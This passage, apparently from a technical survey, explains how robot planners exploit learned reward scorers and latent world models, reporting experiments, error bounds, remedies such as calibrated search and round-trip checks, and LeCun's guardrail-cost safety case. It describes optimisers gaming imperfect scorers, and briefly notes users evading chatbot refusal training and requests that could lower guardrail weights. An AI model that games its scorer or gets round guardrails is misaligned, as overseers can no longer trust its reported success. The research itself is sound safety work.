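| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Perfect scorer, hard search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
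| Drawer, 500 simulated | 898 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) |
| Plate, 500 simulated | 1,111 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) |

Hard search against the learned scorer did worse than the cloned policy in every row. The hopper result is weaker evidence of a problem with the learned scorer, because hard search hurt performance even with a perfect scorer. In most of those runs, the hopper fell over before the episode ended, which a planner that looks only 20 steps ahead can't foresee.

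In the drawer task with human labels, the cloned policy opened the drawer every time, but the planner that started from that policy and searched hard never did. In a recorded episode, the arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it. With simulated labels, the arm lifted its hand into a corner of the workspace that the training data never covered.

More simulated labels helped on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 of them, hard search scored 948 on the drawer and 319 on the plate. Human labels are not always worse than simulated ones. On the plate, hard search scored 1,066 with 300 human labels and 499 with simulated labels for the same pairs.

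The window-opening task shows that leaving familiar states doesn't by itself make a scorer exploitable. Most of the states that the arm reached were outside the labelled data even without search. Yet hard search scored between 375 and 392 at every label budget, compared with 295 for averaging all the proposals equally, which amounts to no search.

Bakshi and Bose checked how the scorer rated the episodes that the robot carried out. On the drawer with simulated labels, the rating rose as the true return fell, which suggests that the planner found states the scorer overrates. On the plate, and on the drawer with human labels, both fell. They think, but do not claim to have proven, that the planner kept choosing plans that scored well at the time but did not hold up after replanning, which would be the optimizer's curse repeated at every step.

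### The 55 pairs that nobody could order

The human labels for the drawer were excellent by the usual standards. They agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where the labeller made a choice. The scorer trained on them predicted 97% of held-out choices, which no other scorer in the experiments beat.

The labeller had answered "can't tell" for 55 of the 300 pairs. To find out whether these pairs mattered, Bakshi and Bose retrained the scorer on different versions of the same data. When they put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 pairs at random gave the same result. But when they kept only the 245 decided pairs, all in their true order, hard search never opened the drawer.

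Correcting the few wrong labels didn't help, and having 55 fewer pairs hurt only when the missing pairs were the close ones. This makes sense because the planner's proposals are small variations on one plan. A scorer can learn from easy comparisons that an open drawer is better than a closed one, yet fail to rank two similar arm movements by how likely they are to open it. Even with perfect labels, 300 pairs were too few to match the cloned policy.

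### Why held-out accuracy gives no warning

Held-out pairs come from the same recordings as the training pairs. For the arm, the noise added to those recordings ranged from none to a lot, which probably made many of the differences easy to see. The planner uses the scorer to rank a much narrower set of plans.

Bakshi and Bose measured how well each scorer's ratings correlated with the true returns of the planner's proposals. The drawer scorer with 500 simulated labels had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its correlation on the proposals was only 0.07. In contrast, the hopper scorer's correlation with the true reward was just 0.08 per step on the labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals.

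The correlation on the proposals predicts how a small amount of initial search affects the true return. In 11 of 13 settings, the prediction was within 6% of the measured effect. With more search, the true return follows roughly the same curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for language models. It rose and then fell for the walkers, fell from the start for the drawer and plate, and rose throughout for the window. For the drawer, the initial effect changed from harmful to helpful at about 1,200 simulated labels.

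Adding noise to a good plan to create proposals usually makes the plan worse. On the window task, the noise lowered the plans' true return by 0.33 standard deviations and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0, so search improved the return overall. On the other tasks, the noise lowered the return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and selection with the learned scorers recovered only part of that loss.

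### The same problem in other robot systems

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *DiVeR* (2026) describes a common way to improve them, called best-of-N, in which the model generates N short sequences of actions and the robot uses the one that a learned verifier scores highest.

Bakshi and Bose tested this kind of selection on the arm, using noisy copies of the cloned policy's action as candidates. With a verifier trained on 500 simulated pairs, choosing the best of 16 candidates scored 530 on the drawer and 375 on the plate, while a single noisy action scored 755 and 878. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single noisy action for every number of candidates they tried.

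They also replaced the drawer scorer with one that sees only camera images. Its held-out accuracy was almost the same, at 87%, but hard search opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs. When the planner used a learned model instead of the simulator, harder search still lowered the true return on both tasks they tried.

Existing robot scorers may have even more trouble with close comparisons. *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) compared three of them with human preferences. The scorers agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for tool use, where guessing would score 50%.

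Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 robot verifiers in *No Free Checker* and concluded that a verifier's agreement rate holds only for the kind of behaviour it was measured on. One verifier was eight percentage points less accurate on video generated by a world model than on recordings of the same tasks. They found little research on how far a robot can optimise against a verifier before the score stops tracking performance on the task. To check for this, they suggest rating the robot's behaviour with a panel of verifiers not used in its training and reporting how much of the apparent improvement the panel confirms.

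### A limit on how misleading a search can be

Bakshi and Bose also derive how far a scorer's errors can mislead a planner at a single step. Suppose the planner gives each proposal i a weight wᵢ, scaled so that the weights average 1. Let eᵢ be the proposal's score minus its true value.

1. The apparent gain from searching is the average of (wᵢ − 1) × scoreᵢ. This is how much better the weighted proposals look than the unweighted ones.
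2. The true gain is the same average with true values in place of scores.
3. The difference between the two is therefore the average of (wᵢ − 1) × eᵢ.
4. Since wᵢ − 1 averages zero, subtracting the mean error from every eᵢ changes nothing. An error that is the same for every proposal does no harm.
5. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes.

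This gives

|apparent gain − true gain| ≤ σ × s

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and s is the square root of the average of (wᵢ − 1)². The quantity s measures how far the search moves from equal weights. It is also the √χ² in Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, applied here to a single batch of plans.

Suppose a scorer overrates one of four plans by 4 points and scores the other three correctly, and the planner always picks the overrated plan. The scorer overrates the four plans by 1 point on average, so the search overstates its gain by 4 − 1 = 3. Both σ and s are √3, so the bound is also 3. No smaller bound can hold for every scorer with this spread of errors.

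*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) and Huang and colleagues' work on best-of-N use a similar bound for language models. Bakshi and Bose's version is tighter, and it drops to zero when the planner does not search.

### When the rule turns search off

If the planner knows σ, the gain it can guarantee is

apparent gain − σ × s

A little more weight on plan i raises the apparent gain in proportion to its score, and raises the deduction in proportion to σ × (wᵢ − 1)/s. At the best weights, these effects balance for every plan that still has some weight, which makes the weight a straight-line function of the score:

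wᵢ = max(0, (scoreᵢ − c)/λ), with λ chosen so that λ × s = σ

The cutoff c keeps the average weight at 1. These χ² weights come from *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence* (2021). *Inferring Smooth Control* (2022) describes that method as essentially a combination of CEM and MPPI, because it keeps an elite group of plans but weights them unequally. Bakshi and Bose's contribution is the choice of λ.

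By the same inequality, the apparent gain can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores times s. If σ is at least as large as that standard deviation, no set of weights can guarantee a gain. The rule then gives every proposal equal weight, so it doesn't search.

Suppose four plans score 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the standard deviation of the scores is 1.12:

| Error spread σ | Weights under the rule | Guaranteed gain | Guaranteed gain if the planner takes the top plan |
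|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.59, 3.41 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0, 0.52, 1.33, 2.15 | 0.09 | −0.23 |
| 1.2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −0.58 |

Taking the top plan gets riskier as the number of proposals grows. The best of 256 scores from a bell curve is about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, but putting all the weight on one of 256 plans makes s about 16, so the guarantee disappears even if the errors vary only a fifth as much as the scores.

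That is a worst case, and real errors usually do less harm. Bakshi and Bose tested the rule on the planner's proposals at 2,042 states, using the true spread of the errors. The rule never lost, and its average gain ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations across settings. Standard hard search gained more on average in 10 of the 13 settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A robot that replans 150 times in an episode has many chances to reach such a state.

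### Estimating the error from 100 pairs

A robot has no measure of how wrong its scorer is. Designers could train several scorers and use their disagreement as an estimate, but in these experiments the disagreement understated the true spread by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels make some of the same mistakes.

Bakshi and Bose instead take 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and have them ranked by true return or by a person. If the scorer orders a share c of the pairs the same way, the estimated correlation is

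ρ = sin(π × (c − ½))

and σ is √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores. At c = 75%, ρ is 0.71 and σ is 71% of that standard deviation. At 60%, ρ is 0.31 and σ is 95% of it, so the planner barely searches. At 50% or below, it doesn't search at all. The formula assumes that scores and true values follow bell curves. With only 100 pairs, a measured share of 60% could easily be off by five percentage points, which would put ρ anywhere from 0.16 to 0.45.

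### Comparing the remedies

A cautious ensemble lowers a plan's score when its scorers disagree. Five scorers rate each plan, and the planner uses their average minus their standard deviation. If four of them give a plan 9 and the fifth gives it 4, the average is 8 and the cautious score is 6. If all five wrongly give it 9, the standard deviation is zero and the score stays at 9.

Earlier work on language models had found both outcomes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) saw no decline in true quality with cautious ensembles, even when choosing the best of 12,500 answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles helped but did not stop exploits that worked on every member, such as overly short summaries when the scorers rewarded factual accuracy.

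The table shows how the main remedies performed in Bakshi and Bose's experiments. The calibrated rule used 100 pairs ranked by true return, and its figures are averages over five separate calibrations.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, simulated labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
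| Equal weights (no search) | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |
| Standard hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| χ² weights, fixed temperature | 364 | 303 | 480 (5/10) | 211 (0/10) | 448 (7/10) |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| χ² weights, automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
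| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |
| Optimistic CEM | 423 | 195 | 260 (2/10) | 129 (0/10) | 68 (0/10) |

The cautious ensemble worked well on the drawer with simulated labels, where the planner was reaching strange states and the five scorers gave them different scores. It helped little on the plate or on the drawer with human labels, where the scorers mostly made the same errors.

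Simply switching to χ² weights at a low temperature made little difference on the arm. When the two kinds of weights move the planner equally far from its proposals, they give similar true returns, so the benefit of χ² weights comes mainly from keeping the planner closer to its proposals.

The calibrated rule was the only remedy that succeeded in every run on the arm. With human labels, all five calibrations turned search off, so the rule's result matches the one for equal weights. The rule is good at preventing damage from search, but on the drawer and plate tasks it never beat equal weights, and running the cloned policy directly, without search, was better still. On the window task, where search helps, the rule lost some of the benefit because it is conservative.

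Optimistic CEM adds the scorers' standard deviation to their average, the opposite of what a cautious ensemble does. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar bonus for uncertainty while a robot is still collecting preferences, because uncertain plans are the most informative to label, and stops planning this way once the labels run out. Bakshi and Bose's version shows the risk of continuing to search for high scores after that. It was the strongest optimiser with a perfect scorer, but on the arm it exploited the learned scorers the most. Removing the bonus didn't prevent the failure, so the strength of the search probably contributed more to it than the optimism did.

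The most effective remedy was to label the planner's own behaviour. On the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 simulated labels, let the planner search against it, and then collected another 250 labels on pairs from the resulting episodes. Hard search then scored 834 and opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, whereas with 500 ordinary labels it scored 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, with 10 successes in 10 runs, which beat the cloned policy and matched the result for 2,000 ordinary labels. The new labels seem to work because they cover the plans that the search tends to select, including its mistakes. The result is promising, but it comes from one task and one round of relabelling.

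### When the same person checks the scorer

Most of the calibrations used the true return, which a real robot wouldn't have. Bakshi and Bose therefore each ranked 100 pairs of proposals for the drawer scorer, which was trained on labels from one of them. With that person's rankings, the rule allowed too much search, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other's rankings, it allowed very little search, and the drawer opened every time.

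Ties were part of the problem, because both people answered "can't tell" for about 70% of the pairs. The pairs they did decide were presumably the easy ones, so the scorer looked better than it was. After a correction for ties, the first author's rankings also led to 10 successes in 10 runs.

The correction can't remove a bias that the labeller and the scorer share. Random labelling mistakes lower the measured agreement and make the rule more cautious, but shared mistakes raise the measured agreement. If the person labelling clips of the household robot overlooks displaced rugs, the scorer will learn to give them no weight. The same person's rankings would then agree with the scorer's higher scores for dragging the rug. Someone who had no part in the original labelling would be a better judge, unless they overlook displaced rugs too.

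The guarantee is also limited to the choice among 20-step plans. On the plate, the planner's choices under hard search were good when judged over 20 steps, and the loss came from later effects. The calibrated rule still helped there, perhaps because a gentler search stays closer to a policy that already works.

All these results come from simulated tasks and small scorers, and most of them from only 10 runs. The human labels for the arm came from just two people, who also wrote the study. Real robots may have larger scorers trained on far more data, but their designers would still need to test those scorers on the planner's own proposals. When a robot opens a real drawer, there is no true return to rank those proposals by.

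## Plans that succeed only in the planner's own predictions

In most of Bakshi and Bose's experiments, the mistakes came from the scorer. A planner can also fail because its world model predicts the wrong outcome, as when the household robot's model misplaced the chair. That error existed before planning began, but searching over many plans also tends to favour plans that the model wrongly predicts will go well.

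### Planning towards a picture

Many recent robot planners use a latent world model, which predicts the future as lists of numbers, called vectors, instead of as images. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, describe one that learns from recorded movements and takes a picture as its goal:

1. An encoder, a network already trained on images, turns the current camera image and the goal picture into vectors.
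2. A second network takes the recent vectors and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the vectors that would follow. It learned from the recordings by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the encoded images that came next.
3. The cost of the plan is the squared distance between its last predicted vector and the goal's vector.
4. CEM searches for the plan with the lowest cost, and the robot replans as it goes.

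If the goal's vector were (3, 4) and a plan's predicted end were (3, 2), the cost would be 4, though real vectors are much longer. Nobody has to write a formula for the task or choose a penalty weight. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote DINO-WM, has proposed a broader design for AI systems built around planners of this kind.

The distance used as the cost can be a bad measure of progress even when the predictions are right. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found that in an arena divided by a wall, the cost stops rising about 80 units from the goal and falls beyond about 120, so driving away from the goal can lower the cost. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the world model with the real simulator, and the planner still failed when the target lay beyond the five steps it looked ahead.

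### An attack on the planner's own model

An adversarial image is one that someone has optimised until a classifier mislabels it. For example, a classifier can label a mosaic of coloured blocks "tabby cat" with 99% confidence. A planner runs a similar search, but it adjusts actions instead of pixels, and it tries to lower the predicted cost instead of raising a classifier's confidence.

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of a plan that worked only in the planner's own predictions, in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. They trained a network on about half a million steps of data from a simulated chemical reactor, then searched for valve settings that would raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. The plan moved the valves abruptly. The reactor behaved very differently from what the network had predicted, and the pressure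 went over its limit.

The remedy was to penalize unfamiliar plans using a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove added noise from recorded data. The network changes an unfamiliar stretch of operation much more than a familiar one, so the size of the change can serve as the penalty. With this penalty, the reactor reached the new rate in about ten hours, much faster than under its ordinary controllers.

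On the half-cheetah task, gradient ascent on the predicted reward failed completely without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it. The penalty raised the score of the cross-entropy method (CEM) from 10,955 to 12,967, but that gain is less certain because the scores varied by about 3,000. Gradient ascent was the more efficient optimiser, and it exploited the model more than CEM did.

### Eleven iterations beat thirty

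In the preprint *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often this happens in released latent world models. In one task, Wall, an agent must go through a door into another room. The planner uses DINO-WM's predictions and runs CEM for 30 iterations, with 300 candidates in each. Tian and colleagues executed the plan CEM had reached after each iteration, always from the same starting point.

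Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, so the planner could not detect the decline.

They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but its execution doesn't. A planner's adversarial rate is

problems that some iteration solves but the final plan fails ÷ problems that some iteration solves

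On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point and lost 64 of them by the end, a rate of 52%. The rate excludes the 26 problems that CEM never solved, so a low rate doesn't mean that a planner is good.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. The rates were between 14% and 68% for seven of them and between 0% and 8% for the other six. Some of the small losses may be chance, because a plan that moves back and forth across the edge of the success zone will succeed at some iterations and fail at others. That can't explain the result on Wall, where the overall success rate dropped by 17 percentage points.

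To see what the search was selecting for, researchers executed 50 candidates from a single iteration and compared their predicted costs with their true costs. At iteration 10 on Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did. By then, CEM was choosing candidates mostly based on the model's errors, probably because the remaining candidates had become so similar that their true costs differed little.

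### Why clipping and novelty scores miss the bad plans

Some of the adversarial plans on Wall used larger actions than any in the training data. Clipping every action to the range of the training data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the rate stayed at 16% because only 3% of the actions had been out of range. The arm's individual movements were ordinary, but the model mispredicted what they would do in sequence. Clipping also rules out some good plans, and it lowered success on Cube from 64% to 61%.

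A novelty score instead measures how much a plan's predicted future differs from the training data. Tian and colleagues tested whether such scores could separate plans that still succeeded from plans that had become adversarial. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

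These scores fail because they are computed from the predicted future, which the search has already optimised to resemble the goal, and the goal is an ordinary scene. On Wall, the predicted end states of all but one of the adversarial plans were as close to the training data as real images are.

Disagreement between several world models may not reveal the errors either. In a driving simulator, *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) found that information about obstacles faded as the model predicted further ahead. The models' disagreement identified obstacles no better than chance, at 0.52, and the planner avoided none of them without extra information. In work by Tian and colleagues, however, penalizing disagreement between five predictors raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 61%.

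### Reading the actions back

A plan contains something that an adversarial image lacks, namely the actions that are supposed to cause the predicted future. Tian and colleagues' round-trip check tests whether the two match:

1. Before planning, a small network learns from the recordings to look at two consecutive vectors and estimate the total of the actions between them.
2. During planning, the world model predicts the vectors for each candidate plan as usual.
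3. The small network reads the action totals back from those predicted vectors.
4. The planner squares the difference between each total and the one in the plan, and averages these over the plan to get the mismatch, r.
5. It adds the mismatch to the cost:

new cost = predicted cost + β × (spread of predicted costs ÷ spread of mismatches) × r

Both spreads are standard deviations over the current batch of candidates. Dividing one by the other puts the two terms on the same scale, so β is the only weight left to set. If a plan's actions total 10 but the predicted movement normally takes a total of 5, the squared difference is 25.

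The idea of reading actions back comes from *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), which tries to recover each action separately. The world models here predict one vector for every five actions. Moves of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 can end in the same place as 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so no network could recover the sequence from the vectors before and after it. The total can be recovered, and it works better as a target. In Tian and colleagues' comparison on Wall, success was 76% with totals and 64% with separate actions.

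The table shows how often the final plan succeeded when the robot carried it out without replanning.

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
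| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check helped in all seven cases with a high adversarial rate, though only slightly on Reacher, a jointed arm whose movements don't combine by simple addition. Success fell in five of the six cases where the rate was not high. Tian and colleagues recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems and using the check only where the rate is high.

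The extra network needs little computation. It trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and it increased planning time by 0.2% and 3.1%, respectively. The designers also have to execute plans to measure the adversarial rate and choose β, which is easy in a simulator but could be expensive on a real robot.

### The wrong labels behind the Wall failures

The worst failures came partly from a mistake in the data. In the images released for Wall, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the matching stored positions it moves only one. The world model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent.

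As a simplified example, suppose the goal is 10 units away. Actions totalling 5 would reach it, but the model predicts that they will move the agent only 5 units. The lowest cost therefore goes to actions totalling 10, which would actually move the agent 20 units.

The model's prediction error on held-out data looked normal, so the usual test did not reveal the problem. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, CEM's success rate rose from 39% to 82% and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. The round-trip check achieved most of that improvement without requiring anyone to know about the bad labels. Correcting the data is still better when someone finds the labeling error. Tian and colleagues report no comparable error for Cube or Reacher, so bad labels probably don't explain every case.

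### What replanning changes

Robots normally replan, which gives them a chance to recover from a bad plan. DINO-WM's standard procedure for Wall also stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans start to get worse. Under that procedure, CEM's first plan solved 54% of the problems, against 66% with the check. By the second plan, the totals had risen to 88% and 89%, so the check mainly saved time. On Cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

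Boney and colleagues found that replanning made exploitation worse on the half-cheetah. Their planner started each search from the previous plan, so search iterations accumulated from one step to the next. Replanning also can't help if the first mistake is irreversible, such as a burst of pressure in a reactor.

### Can a plan satisfy the check and still fail?

The mismatch is one more penalty in the cost function, so the planner also searches for plans that keep it low. Boney and colleagues recognized that the planner could exploit weaknesses in the network meant to stop it from exploiting the world model. They argued that a denoising autoencoder avoids this problem because it learns which direction leads back to familiar data. But that argument applies most directly to a version that uses the direction itself, and their experiments used the simpler penalty.

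The evidence for the round-trip check is mixed. CEM still had an adversarial rate of 10% on Wall with the check in place. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of iterations to 60, success with the check dropped from 76% to 65%. Tian and colleagues don't trace the cause, but a drop would be expected if the search had begun to find plans that pass the check and still fail. On Cube, the same doubling raised success slightly, from 79% to 82%.

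A plan can pass because the check tests only whether the actions and the predicted movement agree. Suppose the household robot's world model leaves out the chair. It predicts that the robot will roll straight across the room, and the actions read back from that prediction match the plan exactly. The mismatch is zero, and the robot hits the chair. In general, the check works only if

λ × (mismatch of the bad plan − mismatch of the good plan) > predicted cost of the good plan − predicted cost of the bad plan

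where λ is the weight on the mismatch. If the two mismatches are equal and the bad plan has the lower predicted cost, no weight is large enough.

Tian and colleagues tested the check only against CEM and MPPI. A search that follows the slope of the cost would be a harder test, since this kind of search defeated Boney and colleagues' unprotected model. Attackers have repeatedly got past detectors of adversarial images by designing their attacks to fool those detectors.

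*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) does use such a search, with a different safeguard. In one example, CEM found a plan with a lower predicted cost than an expert's (4.40 against 4.75), but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest. The paper's planner starts from actions that a network learned from demonstrations. It also decodes the predicted vector into physical quantities, such as positions, and requires those to match the goal too. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. However, the decoder and the original cost use the same predicted vector, so a wrong prediction can satisfy both.

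### When a model reverses the order of two policies

These experiments don't show whether a more accurate world model would remove the problem. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that how far a planner's choice falls short of the best plan depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers, not on the average prediction error. If every predicted cost is within Δ of the true cost, the chosen plan can cost up to 2Δ more than the best one, because the model may underestimate the chosen plan's cost by Δ and overestimate the best plan's by Δ.

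In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) ask when a model can be imperfect and still safe to optimise against. They call a model exploitable if some policy A is better than another policy B in reality but worse according to the model. For the household robot, A might go round the chair and B straight through it.

Their main theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same value. The proof looks at how small changes to a policy affect its value:

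1. At any policy, there is a direction of change that improves the true value fastest and another that improves the predicted value fastest.
2. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other. The policies on either side of that change are then in the wrong order.
3. If the directions are the same throughout a small region, the mathematical form of the value function forces the two rankings to agree everywhere.

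The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. A model that ranks policies incorrectly will put some pair in the wrong order, unless its only mistakes are ties. The theorem adds that such harmless mistakes are impossible on these large sets, even if the designers consider only nearly optimal policies. But it doesn't show that the reversed pair matters much, or that a planner would choose the worse policy. It also doesn't settle the question for a finite list of policies, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues doubt that a simple rule exists for that case.

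### How far ahead a model can safely plan

To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, Bhamidipaty and colleagues count a reversal only if A is better by more than ε in reality and B is better by more than ε in the model. They then derive a safe horizon, the furthest a planner can look ahead without any risk of such a reversal:

H = ½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

The reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The model's error, δ, is the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any result of a single action, in any state. The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for later rewards, so a γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of about ten steps.

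If both reversals exceed ε, the model's errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. A known result bounds the error on any policy for a given δ and horizon, and H is the horizon at which that bound reaches ε.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting δ to 0.0001 makes the model 100 times as accurate but the safe horizon only about nine times as long, at 101 steps. As a rougher rule, any horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe, which gives limits of 10 and 100 steps here.

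Even within the safe horizon, the planner can lose more than ε. The model may predict that B is slightly better when A is actually better by nearly 2ε, and this doesn't count as a reversal because the predicted difference is too small.

A greater difficulty is that δ depends on the model's single worst prediction. If one action in one state always has the same result and the model predicts a different one with certainty, δ is 1, and with ε = 1 the safe horizon shrinks to two steps. The Wall model would probably do this badly, since its errors were usually small but its predictions for a few large actions were completely wrong. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it doesn't cover robots that move continuously.

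## LeCun's proposal to make planners safe with guardrail costs

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants to build advanced AI around planners with learned world models. He argues that these systems would be easier to control than chatbots because engineers could write safety rules directly into the cost function.

### The 2022 architecture

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper, divides an agent into modules:

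- The perception module estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts what would follow from a sequence of actions.
- The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost and carries out its first step.
- The intrinsic cost is a fixed function that scores the agent's immediate "discomfort", such as damage or a low battery. It can also include social terms, such as a lower cost when people nearby are happy.
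- The critic is a trained network that estimates how much intrinsic cost will follow later.
- A short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

The critic learns from the memory. It takes a past state, estimates the later cost, and reduces the squared difference between its estimate and the intrinsic cost recorded some time afterwards. This lets the planner allow for consequences beyond the steps it simulates. The full cost of a state is

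u₁ × IC₁ + u₂ × IC₂ + … + v₁ × TC₁ + v₂ × TC₂ + …

where the IC terms belong to the intrinsic cost and the TC terms to the critic. LeCun insists that no training or outside interference may change the intrinsic cost, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. But the configurator sets the weights, u and v. In the household example, a fixed term for bumper contacts wouldn't protect the chair if the configurator lowered its weight from 100 to 4.

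The agent can also act without planning. In what LeCun calls Mode 1, a trained policy turns the current state directly into an action, without using the world model or the cost. The policy learns by imitating plans found in Mode 2, where the agent runs the full search. The agent can then perform a practised skill without the slow search.

### Guardrails on every plan

In the later version, which LeCun calls objective-driven AI, the cost combines a task objective with guardrail terms that penalise unsafe outcomes, and the planner evaluates both before it acts. LeCun had already mentioned cost terms for safety guardrails in 2022, but the forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* notes that he did not specify what they would be or how the configurator would learn to adjust them.

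LeCun contrasts this with language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) argued that if each token has a chance e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500. The formula assumes that e stays constant and that the model never recovers from a mistake, which is doubtful. LeCun now says that AI can prove mathematical theorems, and long proofs would be almost impossible at such error rates.

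His better argument is about where the safety rules operate. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes bad answers less likely, but users can still find prompts that get around the training. A planner with guardrails would score the predicted outcome of each plan, however the user had worded the request. At full strength, the safety case is:

1. The system can act only by carrying out a plan that it has searched for and scored.
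2. The guardrails apply to every plan at run time, including plans for situations that never came up in training.
3. Users can change the task, but they can't argue the guardrails away.
4. The plan and its predicted results exist before the system acts, so people or programs can inspect them.
5. When a guardrail proves inadequate, engineers can revise it without retraining the whole system.

According to *Steering the future of AI*, a Digital Watch session report, LeCun believes planners with guardrail costs would be safe by construction, and he compares this approach to the careful engineering and regulation of aircraft. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he argued that laws are objective functions that people have designed for one another for millennia.

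LeCun's argument deserves to be taken seriously, because some of the exploits in simulated robots and driving planners went away when designers added the right term to the cost function. His analogy with laws is less reassuring, since people also search laws for loopholes, and a planner can search for them much faster than a legislature can amend the law.

Two of the case's premises also don't hold in the 2022 design. First, Mode 1 acts without computing the cost, so its safety depends on what the policy learned, much as a chatbot's safety depends on what the chatbot learned. Designers could fix this by checking every Mode 1 action against the guardrails, though this would slow it down. Second, if users' requests reach the configurator, someone might find a request that makes it lower a guardrail's weight. The obvious remedy is to prevent the configurator from changing those weights.

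### AMI Labs and the statements of 2026

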